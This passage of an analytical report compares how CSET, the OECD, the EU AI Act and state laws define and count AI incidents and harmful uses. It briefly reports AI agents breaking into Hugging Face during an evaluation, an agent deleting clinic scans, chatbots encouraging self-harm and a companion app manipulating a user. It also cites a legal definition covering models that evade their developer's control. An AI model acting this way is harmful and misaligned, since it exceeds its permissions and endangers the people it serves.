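Hoffmann and Frase let users of the framework define "AI system" for themselves, but in their own coding they excluded rule-based and statistical formulas. A 2019 study found that a standard formula for estimating kidney function underestimated the risk to Black patients, which probably affected the care of tens of thousands of people over several decades. Under CSET's definition, this harm is not an AI harm. The limit makes sense for research on AI, but it excludes a formula that may have hurt more people than most of the systems in the database.

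### The phone call and the hiring tool

Two examples from CSET's *Understanding AI Harms* show how much the classification of a case as AI harm depends on a direct link between the AI system and the harm: a child's expensive call on a phone with an AI assistant, and a hiring tool that relies on applicants' names.

| Element | Phone call | Hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Whoever pays the bill | Applicants with the wrong names |
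| Harm | Lost money | Lost chances of a job, unequal treatment |
| AI system | The assistant | The tool |
| Direct link | No | Yes |

The phone call has three of the four elements but lacks a direct link to the assistant. The child dialled the number without the assistant's help, and the bill would have been the same on a phone without one. If the child had babbled at the assistant and it had responded by ringing a number in Australia, there would be a direct link and the same bill would be an AI harm. An editor therefore has to know what the software did, which a short news story about the bill may leave out.

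The names changed the hiring tool's recommendations, so the link between the tool and the harm is clear. The type of harm is harder to settle. CSET requires a tangible harm to fall on an identifiable person, even if nobody has identified them. An applicant who would otherwise have got the job meets that condition, because CSET counts the inability to get something of monetary value as a financial loss. For an intangible harm, CSET requires only that the affected group can be described, for example by race or sex.

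The applicant who was marked down for his name would have been rejected anyway, so he lost no income because of the tool and there is no tangible harm. A coder can still record that the tool treated him differently because of a protected characteristic, as long as there is clear evidence of it. CSET instructs coders not to infer discrimination "based on expectation alone".

### What the coders found

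CSET applied its scheme to nearly 300 incidents from the AI Incident Database between June 2022 and June 2024, and then discontinued the work. Two people coded each incident independently. Colleagues reviewed the results and checked a random selection before publication.

The coders answered most of the key questions with yes, no or maybe. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* words the causal link a little more weakly than the framework does. A coder could answer yes if the harm "may not have occurred" had the technology acted differently, whereas Hoffmann and Frase say that it *would* not have occurred. The weaker wording is easier to apply to a news story, which rarely contains enough evidence to establish what would have happened, but it also lets in more doubtful cases.

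Many of the incidents did not meet CSET's definition. These are some of the counts by sector from the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*:

| Sector | All coded incidents | Those meeting CSET's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Information and communication | 82 | 59 |
| Arts, entertainment and recreation | 35 | 19 |
| Transport and storage | 28 | 21 |
| Law enforcement | 16 | 14 |
| Education | 15 | 6 |
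| Health and social work | 15 | 7 |

Across all sectors, 174 of 268 sector labels (65%) belong to incidents that meet CSET's test for AI harm. An incident can have more than one sector, so these are not exact counts of incidents. The database has about as many incidents in education as in law enforcement, but after CSET's test is applied, law enforcement has more than twice as many AI harms. Neither comparison is strong evidence about the wider world, because CSET did not choose its incidents at random. Hoffmann later used a random set of 200 incidents to check her conclusions about how harms occur.

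The page of charts doesn't show how often the two coders agreed. Hoffmann and Frase report only that coders were most consistent about deaths and disagreed more often about intangible harms. Later researchers have had language models do similar work and compared the results with people's. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, asked a model and a panel of people two precisely worded questions about incidents. The model's answers fell within the range of variation among the people, but the researchers consider the test too small to be more than a sanity check. According to MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which uses a language model to classify the same database, the model agrees with an expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, which is a modest standard if the experts often disagree.

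CSET reduced the disagreement partly by recording less. Its coders looked for three kinds of intangible harm: detrimental content such as hate speech, unequal treatment of protected groups, and violations of rights or democratic norms. They had no category for psychological harm or loss of privacy. A coder could have classified Gemini's message telling a student to die as detrimental content, which includes insults and the promotion of self-harm, but could not have recorded the distress it caused. For intangible harm, the coders also stopped distinguishing actual from potential harm, because the reports seldom contained enough detail. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), written when 214 incidents had CSET labels, presents the scheme as an example of what annotation can do, not as a solution to the database's own labelling problems.

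### From hazard to disaster

Governments needed a definition that many countries could accept, and the OECD's experts and officials took more than 18 months to agree on one. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, define an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm of one of four classes. The definition of a *serious* incident has the same structure with higher thresholds. Perset and Aranda aligned it with the one then proposed for the EU's AI Act, so it is useful to see the final EU text beside it:

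| Class | OECD incident | OECD serious incident | EU serious incident, Article 3(49) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Any injury or harm to health | Death or serious harm | Death or serious harm |
| Critical infrastructure | Disruption | Serious and irreversible disruption | Serious and irreversible disruption |
| Rights | Violation of human rights, or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights | Serious violation | Infringement of EU-law duties that protect fundamental rights |
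| Property and surroundings | Harm to property, communities or the environment | Serious harm | Serious harm to property or the environment |

The four classes are broader than their names suggest. Perset and Aranda put psychological harm under health, and hate speech and disinformation under rights. They count financial losses and damage to an organisation's reputation as harm to property. Damage to an election may belong under infrastructure in countries that treat elections as critical infrastructure, and under harm to communities elsewhere. Two countries could therefore record the same event in different classes, which anyone adding up their figures would need to know.

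The definition of an AI hazard covers the same four classes of harm, but replaces "directly or indirectly leads to" with "could plausibly lead to". An editor therefore needs a harm and a chain of causes leading back to the system to record an incident, but only a believable account of how harm might follow to record a hazard. Hazards include near misses and flaws in a system's design, training or operating conditions. Perset and Aranda do not say how probable the harm has to be. Almost any widely used system could plausibly violate somebody's rights at some point, so a register that applied the definition literally could never be complete.

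The top category is an AI disaster, a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope with its own resources. The clinic's deleted scans could fall into any of these categories:

- If the IT firm restores the scans before anyone needs them, the deletion is a hazard.
- If a patient's treatment is delayed and her health suffers, it is an incident.
- If she dies because of the delay, it is a serious incident.
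- If the same agent deletes records at every hospital in a region, and the region can't care for its patients without outside help, it is a disaster.

The agent does the same thing in the first three cases, which differ only in whether a backup existed and how quickly the cancer grew. An engineer trying to prevent the next accident would learn nearly as much from the hazard as from the death, which is a good reason to record both.

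The OECD's definition also covers some harms that CSET's does not. Perset and Aranda say that training a model on proprietary information could infringe copyright, and so could be an incident before anyone uses the model. CSET requires a link to the *behaviour* of an AI system, and infringement during training does not result from the model's behaviour. The OECD definition is better for a novelist whose books were used as training data, while CSET's gives someone studying how AI systems fail fewer irrelevant cases to remove.

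### Twenty-nine questions, seven of them compulsory

Even with a shared definition, countries' records are not comparable if one country records the victim's age and another records the system's version number. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) therefore designed a common form in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*. They collected 88 possible criteria from the AI Incident Database and from the OECD's news monitor, product recall portal and scheme for classifying AI systems. They kept 10 criteria that appeared in at least three of these four sources and added 19 that filled gaps.

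Only seven of the 29 items are mandatory. The person reporting must give a title, a description, supporting material, information about themselves, the severity, the type of harm and how the AI system relates to the incident. The date, the country, the affected parties, the name of the system and the organisation behind it are optional.

Perset and colleagues wanted a form that anyone could complete, and a bystander may not know which company's software was running. But a report could include every compulsory item without saying who was harmed, which is the first of CSET's four elements. Editors will also struggle to tell whether two reports describe the same event if they lack dates and product names. The OECD allows national authorities to make more items compulsory, and they would be wise to start with who was harmed, the date and the product name.

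For the relation between system and incident, the form offers six categories. More than one may apply.

| Category | OECD type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct cause | Direct | A self-driving car misreads road signals and crashes |
| Contributing factor | Direct | A traffic system adds to congestion during an emergency |
| Failure to act | Direct | A fraud detector misses suspicious payments |
| Overreliance or intentional misuse | Indirect | A doctor accepts a wrong treatment suggested by a diagnostic tool |
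| Human error | Indirect | A data scientist trains a system on flawed data |
| Failure to comply with the law | Indirect | A system breaks data protection law while working as intended |

This is more informative than CSET's yes, no or maybe. For the clinic, one could tick both "direct cause", because the agent deleted the scans, and "human error", because the IT firm configured the agent badly and the manager gave a vague instruction. All the parties stay in the record, whichever one the person reporting blames.

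The OECD and CSET, however, use the word "direct" differently. When a doctor follows a diagnostic tool's wrong treatment recommendation, the OECD calls the tool's involvement indirect. CSET would find a direct link, since the patient would not have been harmed if the tool had given the right answer. A researcher who merged the two sets of records and kept only the "direct" harms would lose such cases from the OECD's records but keep them from CSET's.

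In one of the OECD's examples of human error, an autonomous car detects an impending collision and tries to change lanes, but the driver, unaware of the danger, wrongly overrides it. Removing the AI system would not have prevented the crash, so the incident would probably fail CSET's test. It is still worth recording, because better warnings might have persuaded the driver to let the car steer, but counting it as a harm done by AI would be a mistake.

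### The EU's serious incident

The definition has legal consequences under the AI Act. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, and Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report theirs to the EU's AI Office. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has published a separate template for these models and said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

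The EU's wording is narrower than the OECD's in most respects. It has no category for harm to communities and excludes near misses. But the clause on fundamental rights omits the word "serious", so on a literal reading even a small infringement qualifies, while an injury has to be serious. A recruitment tool that unlawfully rejected one applicant because of her sex might therefore be reportable, while a robot that broke a worker's finger might not be.

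The deadlines are in two places. Article 73 sets them for high-risk systems. For the general-purpose models, the Act says only "without undue delay", and the EU's voluntary code of practice supplies the numbers. These are the longest times a company may wait:

| What happened | Article 73 | Code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
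| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days | 15 days |

The five-day deadline covers events such as the theft of a model's parameters, which Article 3(49) does not mention. This difference mattered in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The evaluator METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 agents joined the attack. OpenAI filed a serious incident report. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required one. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

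Lawyers could disagree about how to classify the break-in. It was plainly a cybersecurity breach, so the code's five-day deadline seems to apply. Under Article 3(49), though, somebody would have to show serious harm to property, an infringement of rights (perhaps through access to personal data) or one of the other listed results. CSET's coders would have found the case easier, because there was an identifiable victim and the agents' behaviour led directly to the intrusion. California's definition of a "critical safety incident" also includes some events that have only raised the risk of a catastrophe. The European Commission has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

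Guidance on Article 73 might settle some of these questions for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) records that the Commission released a draft and a reporting template on 26 September 2025. Companies could comment until 7 November, and the Commission asked for examples of how the Article 73 duty overlaps with other reporting rules. Latham & Watkins, in *European Commission publishes draft guidance*, expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, when the duty itself was due to begin. The draft shows the Commission's thinking in 2025 and is not settled guidance.

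The Digital Omnibus, the package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, as Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and the later one is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Article 73 concerns only high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect before those dates. The duty on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025.

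Mengesha and colleagues complain that the EU's definition leaves out many harms that people would ordinarily call serious. The Turkish news outlets that lost most of their traffic are a good example. Under the OECD's definition, their financial losses count as harm to property, which makes the case an incident. Google would not have to report it under Article 73 of the AI Act, because ranking search results is not a high-risk use. Even when companies do report, no EU body is required to combine or publish the reports, so the public will continue to depend on registers built from the news.

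### Why the drafters left terms open

Critics can fairly say that the central terms have no fixed meaning. CSET does not define AI and deliberately leaves open how a system must be involved in a harm. The OECD does not define "plausibly", and Perset and Aranda say that each jurisdiction may decide what counts as serious.

The drafters had reasons for this. Hoffmann and Frase point out that ideas of harm depend on local law and custom, and that technical definitions of AI require information that news reports rarely contain. Researchers who study chatbots also need a different definition from those who study all automated decisions. The OECD wanted terms that countries with different laws could share. Perset and colleagues also hope the differences will show how people in different places perceive incidents.

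CSET's version of this flexibility is more defensible because CSET says that anyone who adapts the framework should write down their definitions, with examples of borderline cases, so that others can see where two sets of records differ. If a country adopts the OECD's terms without publishing its own threshold for "serious", other countries can't interpret its figures.

Better definitions would not fix the registers' dependence on the press. More than 99% of the reports in the AI Incident Database were in English in March 2023. The OECD's monitor takes incidents from news outlets selected by web traffic, although the OECD plans to accept reports from the public as well. Hoffmann adds that some harms never appear as separate incidents, such as the effects of AI's energy use or of pupils relying too much on AI.

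### Counting the same harm twice

Mengesha and colleagues tested how closely two registers agree about chatbots and self-harm in the United States. They first defined who was at risk, what exposed them to the harm, which event to count and over what period. They set out to count conversations in which a user sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or behavior or failed to discourage them.

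The AI Incident Database had 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, while the OECD's monitor had 8 and 77. Most of the difference came from duplicates and from general articles about the problem. After the researchers removed these from the OECD's results, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The AI Incident Database had six individual cases for 2025.

The number of harms per entry varied even more. The 12 entries for 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations, nearly all of them from two entries. One was based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other on a study of chatbot characters designed to promote harm. A chart of such figures would show a steep rise, mainly because these two documents were published.

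To get a better estimate, Mengesha and colleagues combined OpenAI's figures on its users and its models' responses with data on the use of other chatbots:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Those with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% |

The number of harmful responses rose by about two-thirds in 2025, while the share of conversations that contained one fell by nearly half. The estimate is rough because it assumes that people use other chatbots as they use ChatGPT and that those chatbots respond about as well as ChatGPT does. Allowing for the uncertainty, the researchers gave 59% weight to the conclusion that use was growing while harm per conversation fell, and 10% to the conclusion that both rose. The remaining 31% was too uncertain to classify.

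Even the highest count from the registers is a small fraction of 4 million. Most of these conversations end without an injury anyone could report, and users rarely tell a journalist about them. Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from the companies that run the chatbots for harms this private.

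## How do laws single out harmful uses of AI?

Most legislators who want to prevent harm from AI ban particular uses of it or set conditions on them, rather than regulating kinds of software. They have to describe these uses in advance, whereas incident registers record harms that have already happened and the AI systems behind them. In the EU, for example, an employer who uses a language model to draft the staff newsletter has few special duties. If the employer uses the same model to rank job applicants, the AI Act classes the system as high-risk. The Act bans using it to infer employees' emotions from their voices, except for medical or safety reasons.

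### What the AI Act bans

Article 5 of the Act contains the bans. Its current text, in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers ten practices:

| Practice | Condition for the ban |
|---|---|
| Manipulating or deceiving people | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely |
| Exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely |
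| Scoring people on their social behaviour or personality | Disproportionate bad treatment, or bad treatment in an unrelated setting |
| Predicting that someone will commit a crime | The prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Building face recognition databases | Untargeted scraping of images from the internet or CCTV |
| Inferring emotions | At work or in education, with the medical and safety exception |
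| Sorting people by biometric data | The aim is to infer race, politics, religion, sexual orientation or similar traits |
| Live biometric identification in public places for law enforcement | No exception applies, such as the search for a missing person |
| Generating realistic sexual images of identifiable people | They have not explicitly consented |
| Generating child sexual abuse material | No defence applies under national law |

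Only the bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerability require significant harm. Legislators decided that most of the other banned practices were bad enough in themselves. A company that scrapes millions of face images to build a recognition database breaks the law even if none of the people pictured ever notices.

The manipulation ban has four conditions, and all of them must hold:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones.
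2. The objective or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. As a result, someone takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The AI companion that sends a lonely man reproachful messages whenever he sees his friends is plausibly using a manipulative technique. If he cancels an evening out because of the messages, they have changed his decision, though the company could argue that guilt doesn't stop anyone from making an informed decision. One lost evening is hardly a significant harm, but losing all his friends over a year might be.

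The ban can apply even if the company did not want this result, because the effect is enough. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* confirms that no intention to manipulate is required, which fits awkwardly with the word "purposefully" in the Act. Proving the case would still be difficult, because it depends on what the man would have decided without the messages, and nobody can observe that.

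The German regulator's *Prohibited practices* page gives the clearer examples of a chatbot that promotes self-harm and a toy that encourages children to try dangerous challenges.

### High-risk uses and the way out

A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that EU safety law already covers and that an outside body has to approve, such as some medical devices. Since July 2026, software that only adds convenience or improves performance doesn't count as a safety component of such a product, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

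A system is also high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act. The annex covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. It lists particular uses within each area, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that the list is exhaustive. A high-risk system can still be lawful, but its provider, the company that puts it on the market, has duties that include managing its risks, testing it and examining its training data for bias.

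Classification depends on the use the provider intends, and the provider must classify the system before releasing it. A system can be high-risk even if it has harmed no one. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) states that there is "NO human-in-the-loop exemption", so a system can also be high-risk when a person makes the final decision.

There is another exemption, for listed systems that pose no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider has to show that the system does one of four things:

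- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, for instance by flagging contradictions in a finished text.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, such as a teacher's inconsistent grading, and doesn't replace or influence the original judgement without proper human review.
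- It prepares for an assessment, for example by indexing files.

The Commission's draft rules out any separate assessment of how dangerous the system is, so in practice "significant risk" depends on how much the system influences a decision. This test is easy to apply but imperfect. Under the draft, software that returns incomplete visa forms to applicants would count as procedural. If the software wrongly rejects a complete form, the applicant could miss a deadline and suffer as much as if an official had refused her visa.

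Providers judge for themselves whether a system qualifies for the exemption, but they must document their reasoning, register the system and show the documents to the authorities on request. The exemption never covers systems that profile people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things like someone's work performance, health or reliability.

### A CV-screening tool

Suppose a firm sells software that handles CVs. Article 5 doesn't ban it, unless it does something like inferring applicants' religion from their faces. But recruitment is in Annex III, which names the placing of targeted job advertisements, the filtering of applications and the evaluation of candidates. The result therefore depends on what the software does. The Commission's draft discusses several versions:

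| What the software does | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Displays each applicant's employment history unaltered | May fall outside the listed use | It doesn't assess anyone |
| Converts file formats and sorts degrees into standard categories | May be exempt | The task is preparatory |
| Writes a job description from tasks and qualifications that a recruiter has chosen | Exempt | The task is narrow and procedural |
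| Chooses the necessary qualifications itself | High-risk | It affects who can get the job |
| Ranks applicants for a recruiter, who can overrule it | High-risk | It influences who reaches the shortlist |

The ranking tool would not qualify for the exemption even if its influence were small, because scoring people's suitability for a job is almost certainly profiling. The firm also could not get the exemption by selling the converter and the ranking tool as separate modules, because the European Commission would treat them as one system if their joint output influences decisions about applicants.

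A tool that never evaluates applicants can also lose the exemption by profiling other people. Software that compares recruiters' decisions with earlier ones might be exempt because it detects patterns, but not if it evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

A ranking tool is high-risk whether or not it discriminates, for example by marking people down for their names. The label is a reason to inspect the tool and doesn't mean that it has been found to do harm. The duties that come with the label are supposed to reveal any discrimination, and EU equality law prohibits the discrimination itself.

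All these examples come from draft guidelines of May 2026, although the Act required the guidelines by 2 February. The Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026).

### How the list changes

The Commission can add uses to Annex III without new legislation, but only within the eight existing areas and only if the risk is at least as great as that of a use already listed. It has to consider, among other things, how much harm the use has already done, whether people can opt out, how much power the deployer has over them and how easily someone could reverse the outcome. To create a ninth area or ban another practice, the EU has to amend the Act itself.

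In March 2026, the Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament each added a version of the bans on sexual material to the Commission's proposal of November 2025, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI 'nudifier' apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) links the decision to worldwide outrage that year over nude pictures of real people that Elon Musk's chatbot Grok had produced without their consent. The bans apply from 2 December 2026.

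The "nudification" ban covers realistic images, video and audio that expose an identifiable person's intimate parts or show the person in sexual activity. Cartoons fall outside it, and so does changing the background of an intimate picture that already exists. The rules differ for those who supply a system and those who use it:

- A provider may not release a system intended to make such material. Nor may it release one that foreseeably and reproducibly makes it, without significant technical modification, if the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent this.
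- A deployer breaks the law only by using a system for the purpose of making such material.

A company that sells a general image generator without filters may therefore be breaking the law, but a designer who uses it to draw landscapes is not. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, confirms this and adds that deployers are not liable for producing such images by accident. The test for providers resembles negligence because they must guard against misuse they could have foreseen.

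The same regulation postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for Annex III uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to its preamble, technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late, which made compliance harder than expected. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objects in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the delay extends "the period before important safeguards apply". Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament who helped steer the changes, defended them in the Parliament's *AI Act* press release as establishing legal certainty while preserving the Act's structure.

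McNamara has a point, because companies can't easily meet unfinished standards. But defining a CV-screening tool as high-risk doesn't help someone it rejects in early 2027.

### Intent in Texas

Texas legislators first considered a bill closer to the European model. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 1709* defined "algorithmic discrimination" as unlawful discrimination created by an AI system, regardless of intent. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to protect consumers from foreseeable discrimination. Legislators replaced it with a law that has no high-risk category and under which liability depends mostly on intent.

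The law has been in force since 1 January 2026. Under the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), its text in the state's business code, companies may not develop or deploy an AI system:

- in a way that "intentionally aims" to encourage self-harm, violence or crime
- with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group
- with the sole intent of impairing people's constitutional rights

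They also may not develop or distribute one with the sole intent of producing child sexual abuse material or unlawful sexual deepfakes.

A disparate impact, meaning worse results for one group than for another, isn't enough by itself to prove an intent to discriminate. Suppose the CV-screening tool turns down far more Black applicants than equally qualified white ones, and the employer bought it only to save time. The state's attorney general would need further evidence to bring a case, such as an email showing that a manager chose the tool because it turned down more Black applicants. The deepfake rule sets a higher bar by requiring "sole intent". A general image generator has other purposes, so its maker would probably not break the rule however many of the prohibited pictures its users produced.

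An intent test also misses negligence. A chatbot might encourage self-harm because its makers trained it to agree with users and never checked what it told people in despair. The makers would probably not have violated the Texas law, since they didn't intend that result, but the EU's manipulation ban could apply. The Texas Legislature's analysis of the bill mentions testimony that unchecked systems may "inadvertently" compromise privacy or perpetuate bias, which an intent test would not cover. *The revised guide to TRAIGA 2.0, the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* criticises legislators for replacing "substantial protections" with a brief section on intent. The final law still presumes that defendants used "reasonable care as required under this chapter", although no section of the chapter now requires it.

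Supporters can reply that developers should be responsible for what they try to do, not for every statistical disparity in a customer's results. The bill's sponsor wanted to protect the public while encouraging AI development in Texas. Law360's *Unique Aspects Of Texas' Approach To AI Regulation* notes that the intent standard matches federal policy under President Trump. An intent test also has the advantage of covering every sector, so a system built to encourage crime is unlawful even if its use isn't on a list.

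Some of the defences in the law are sensible too. A company has 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general can sue, and it escapes liability if it discovered the violation through its own testing. Without the testing defence, a firm that looked for bias in its product would be collecting evidence against itself. Violations that a company can't correct carry penalties of $80,000 to $200,000 each.

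### Consequential decisions in Colorado

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination by high-risk systems and to assess the systems' impact every year, but it never took effect. A federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026), and on 14 May the governor signed a replacement, which is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. When the new law was signed, the AI company x.AI had a legal challenge pending that could delay it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

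The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers "consequential decisions", meaning decisions about people's access to education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care or essential government services, including what they pay or earn. The law applies if an automated system's output materially influences such a decision, for example by scoring or ranking people. The deployer must tell people in advance that it uses the system. If the outcome is adverse, the deployer must explain the system's role within 30 days, let the person correct wrong data and offer human review "to the extent commercially reasonable".

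Under Colorado's new law, an adverse outcome is a setback, whether or not anyone has been wronged. An applicant who loses a job to a stronger candidate after a fair ranking can ask for an explanation, and so can an applicant who was marked down for his name. The law drops the duty to prevent discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). But developers and deployers remain liable under the state's existing discrimination laws, in proportion to their fault, and they can't use a contract to shift that liability to each other.

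Colorado's list of uses excludes advertising, while the EU's includes targeted job advertisements because they determine who hears about a vacancy. A system that showed engineering jobs mainly to men would be high-risk in the EU, but Colorado's new duties would not apply to it.

Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both of Colorado's laws, called the first "pretty aggressive" in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). Technology companies had warned that its costs would drive businesses out of the state, according to the law firm Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. The new version is cheaper for them, and an explanation may help a rejected applicant prove discrimination. However, she must do much of the work of uncovering it, whereas the 2024 law would have required the company to look for discrimination before she applied.

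### High-impact AI in South Korea

South Korea's AI law took effect on 22 January 2026. Under the original 2025 text, translated by CSET as *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a system is "high-impact" if it could significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights and is used in one of the areas the law lists. These include energy, drinking water, health care, nuclear safety, transport, student assessment, and evaluations such as those for jobs and loans. A CV-ranking tool would probably count as high-impact.

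The last item on the list lets the government add, by decree, any other area with a significant impact on life, safety or basic rights. The government can therefore respond faster than the EU to a danger in an unforeseen sector, but companies are less certain which rules will apply to them. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* criticises the draft decree for leaving the definition still unclear and largely letting the science ministry decide which systems counted. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the American technology think tank ITIF, similarly criticises "broad definitions" and "blunt regulatory triggers".

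Yoo (2025), in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*, reported that the ministry refused to suspend the duties but promised flexible enforcement. According to Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content*, there will be no fines for at least a year, and officials will investigate only in exceptional cases, after deaths, human rights violations or damage to the nation. This addresses some concerns about burdens on business. It also means that a law that defines dangerous systems by their *potential* effects will lead to investigations mainly after actual harm.

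### What falls outside

The differences are easiest to see in two cases: a CV-screening tool that gives applicants with certain names lower scores, although nobody intended it to, and the clinic's agent that deleted irreplaceable scans.

| Law | What triggers it | CV-screening tool | Clinic's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | A banned or listed use | High-risk, with duties from December 2027 | Probably not covered |
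| Texas | Mostly intent | No violation without proof of intent | No violation |
| Colorado | Influence on a consequential decision | Notice, explanation and review from January 2027 | Probably not covered |
| South Korea | A listed area and a significant potential impact | Probably high-impact | Possibly high-impact |

Most of these laws would not single out the agent, even though it delayed a patient's cancer treatment. Tidying a shared drive is not a use listed in Annex III, and the agent made no decision about any patient's eligibility for care. South Korea's law might cover the agent because health care is on its list and losing scans can endanger life, but someone would have to argue that file storage is part of providing care.

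Defenders of the EU's list accept such gaps for the sake of certainty, since a company can check the list before releasing a product. In its draft, the Commission also argues that a closed list spares most AI systems an unnecessary burden. Other laws on medical negligence, data protection and product safety may still help the patient. This defence is fairly strong for an accident at a single clinic but weaker for AI companions, because a harm that many people suffer in private may go unnoticed for years before legislators add it to a list.

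General-purpose models are harder to classify because they have no single intended use. Someone can paste CVs into an ordinary chatbot and ask which applicants are best. In the EU, an organisation that builds an agent for sifting CVs takes on its own duties, according to Data Protection Report. The Act also has separate rules for models that pose "systemic risk". Colorado exempts a general chatbot only if its terms forbid using its output in consequential decisions and nobody configures or intends it for such decisions. An employer who uses the chatbot to choose staff anyway would therefore probably be covered, but the developer would not be liable for a use it hadn't intended or advertised.

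This is fair to the extent that the employer chose the use. But if the model learned in training to prefer certain names, only its developer can fix that for every employer at once. The nudification ban avoids this problem by requiring providers to take reasonable steps to prevent a specific result, whatever they built the system for. This approach would be harder to apply to hiring, because a filter can often recognise a nude picture, but a biased ranking of ten applicants looks much like a fair one until someone compares thousands of rankings.

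## How much damage makes a risk catastrophic?

California's SB 53, the 2025 law on frontier models, starts from the size of the damage rather than from a list of dangerous uses, since such lists don't work well for general-purpose models. The largest developers must publish how they assess and reduce risks that meet the law's definition of "catastrophic risk".

New York and Illinois have adopted nearly the same definition. In October 2026, its main figures, 50 people or a billion dollars, also appeared in a draft federal bill that Anthropic had written, and critics accused the company of proposing an acceptable body count.

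### SB 53 clause by clause

The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets several conditions for a catastrophic risk, and all of them must hold:

1. The risk is foreseeable and material.
2. Developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model would materially contribute to the harm.
3. More than 50 people would die or suffer serious injury, or the damage to property would exceed $1 billion.
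4. The harm would arise from a single incident.
5. In that incident, the model would give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or evade the control of its developer or user, or act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft.
6. None of three exclusions applies.

SB 53 sets no minimum probability for a "material" risk. One of the two accidents compared at the start had a 1 in 1,000,000 chance each year of killing 10,000 people. A company could call that chance material or immaterial without contradicting the definition. The law also leaves each large developer to set its own thresholds for deciding which capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk.

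"Materially contribute" is a weaker standard than "cause". If a terrorist group used a model to solve the hardest step in making a nerve agent, the group would still be mainly to blame, but the model would have materially contributed. A model that only translated the group's emails probably would not have.

The third condition counts a death and a serious injury equally, and the law does not define "serious injury". Property includes intangible property. Damage to an election or to people's rights counts only if it also injures people or causes someone to lose property.

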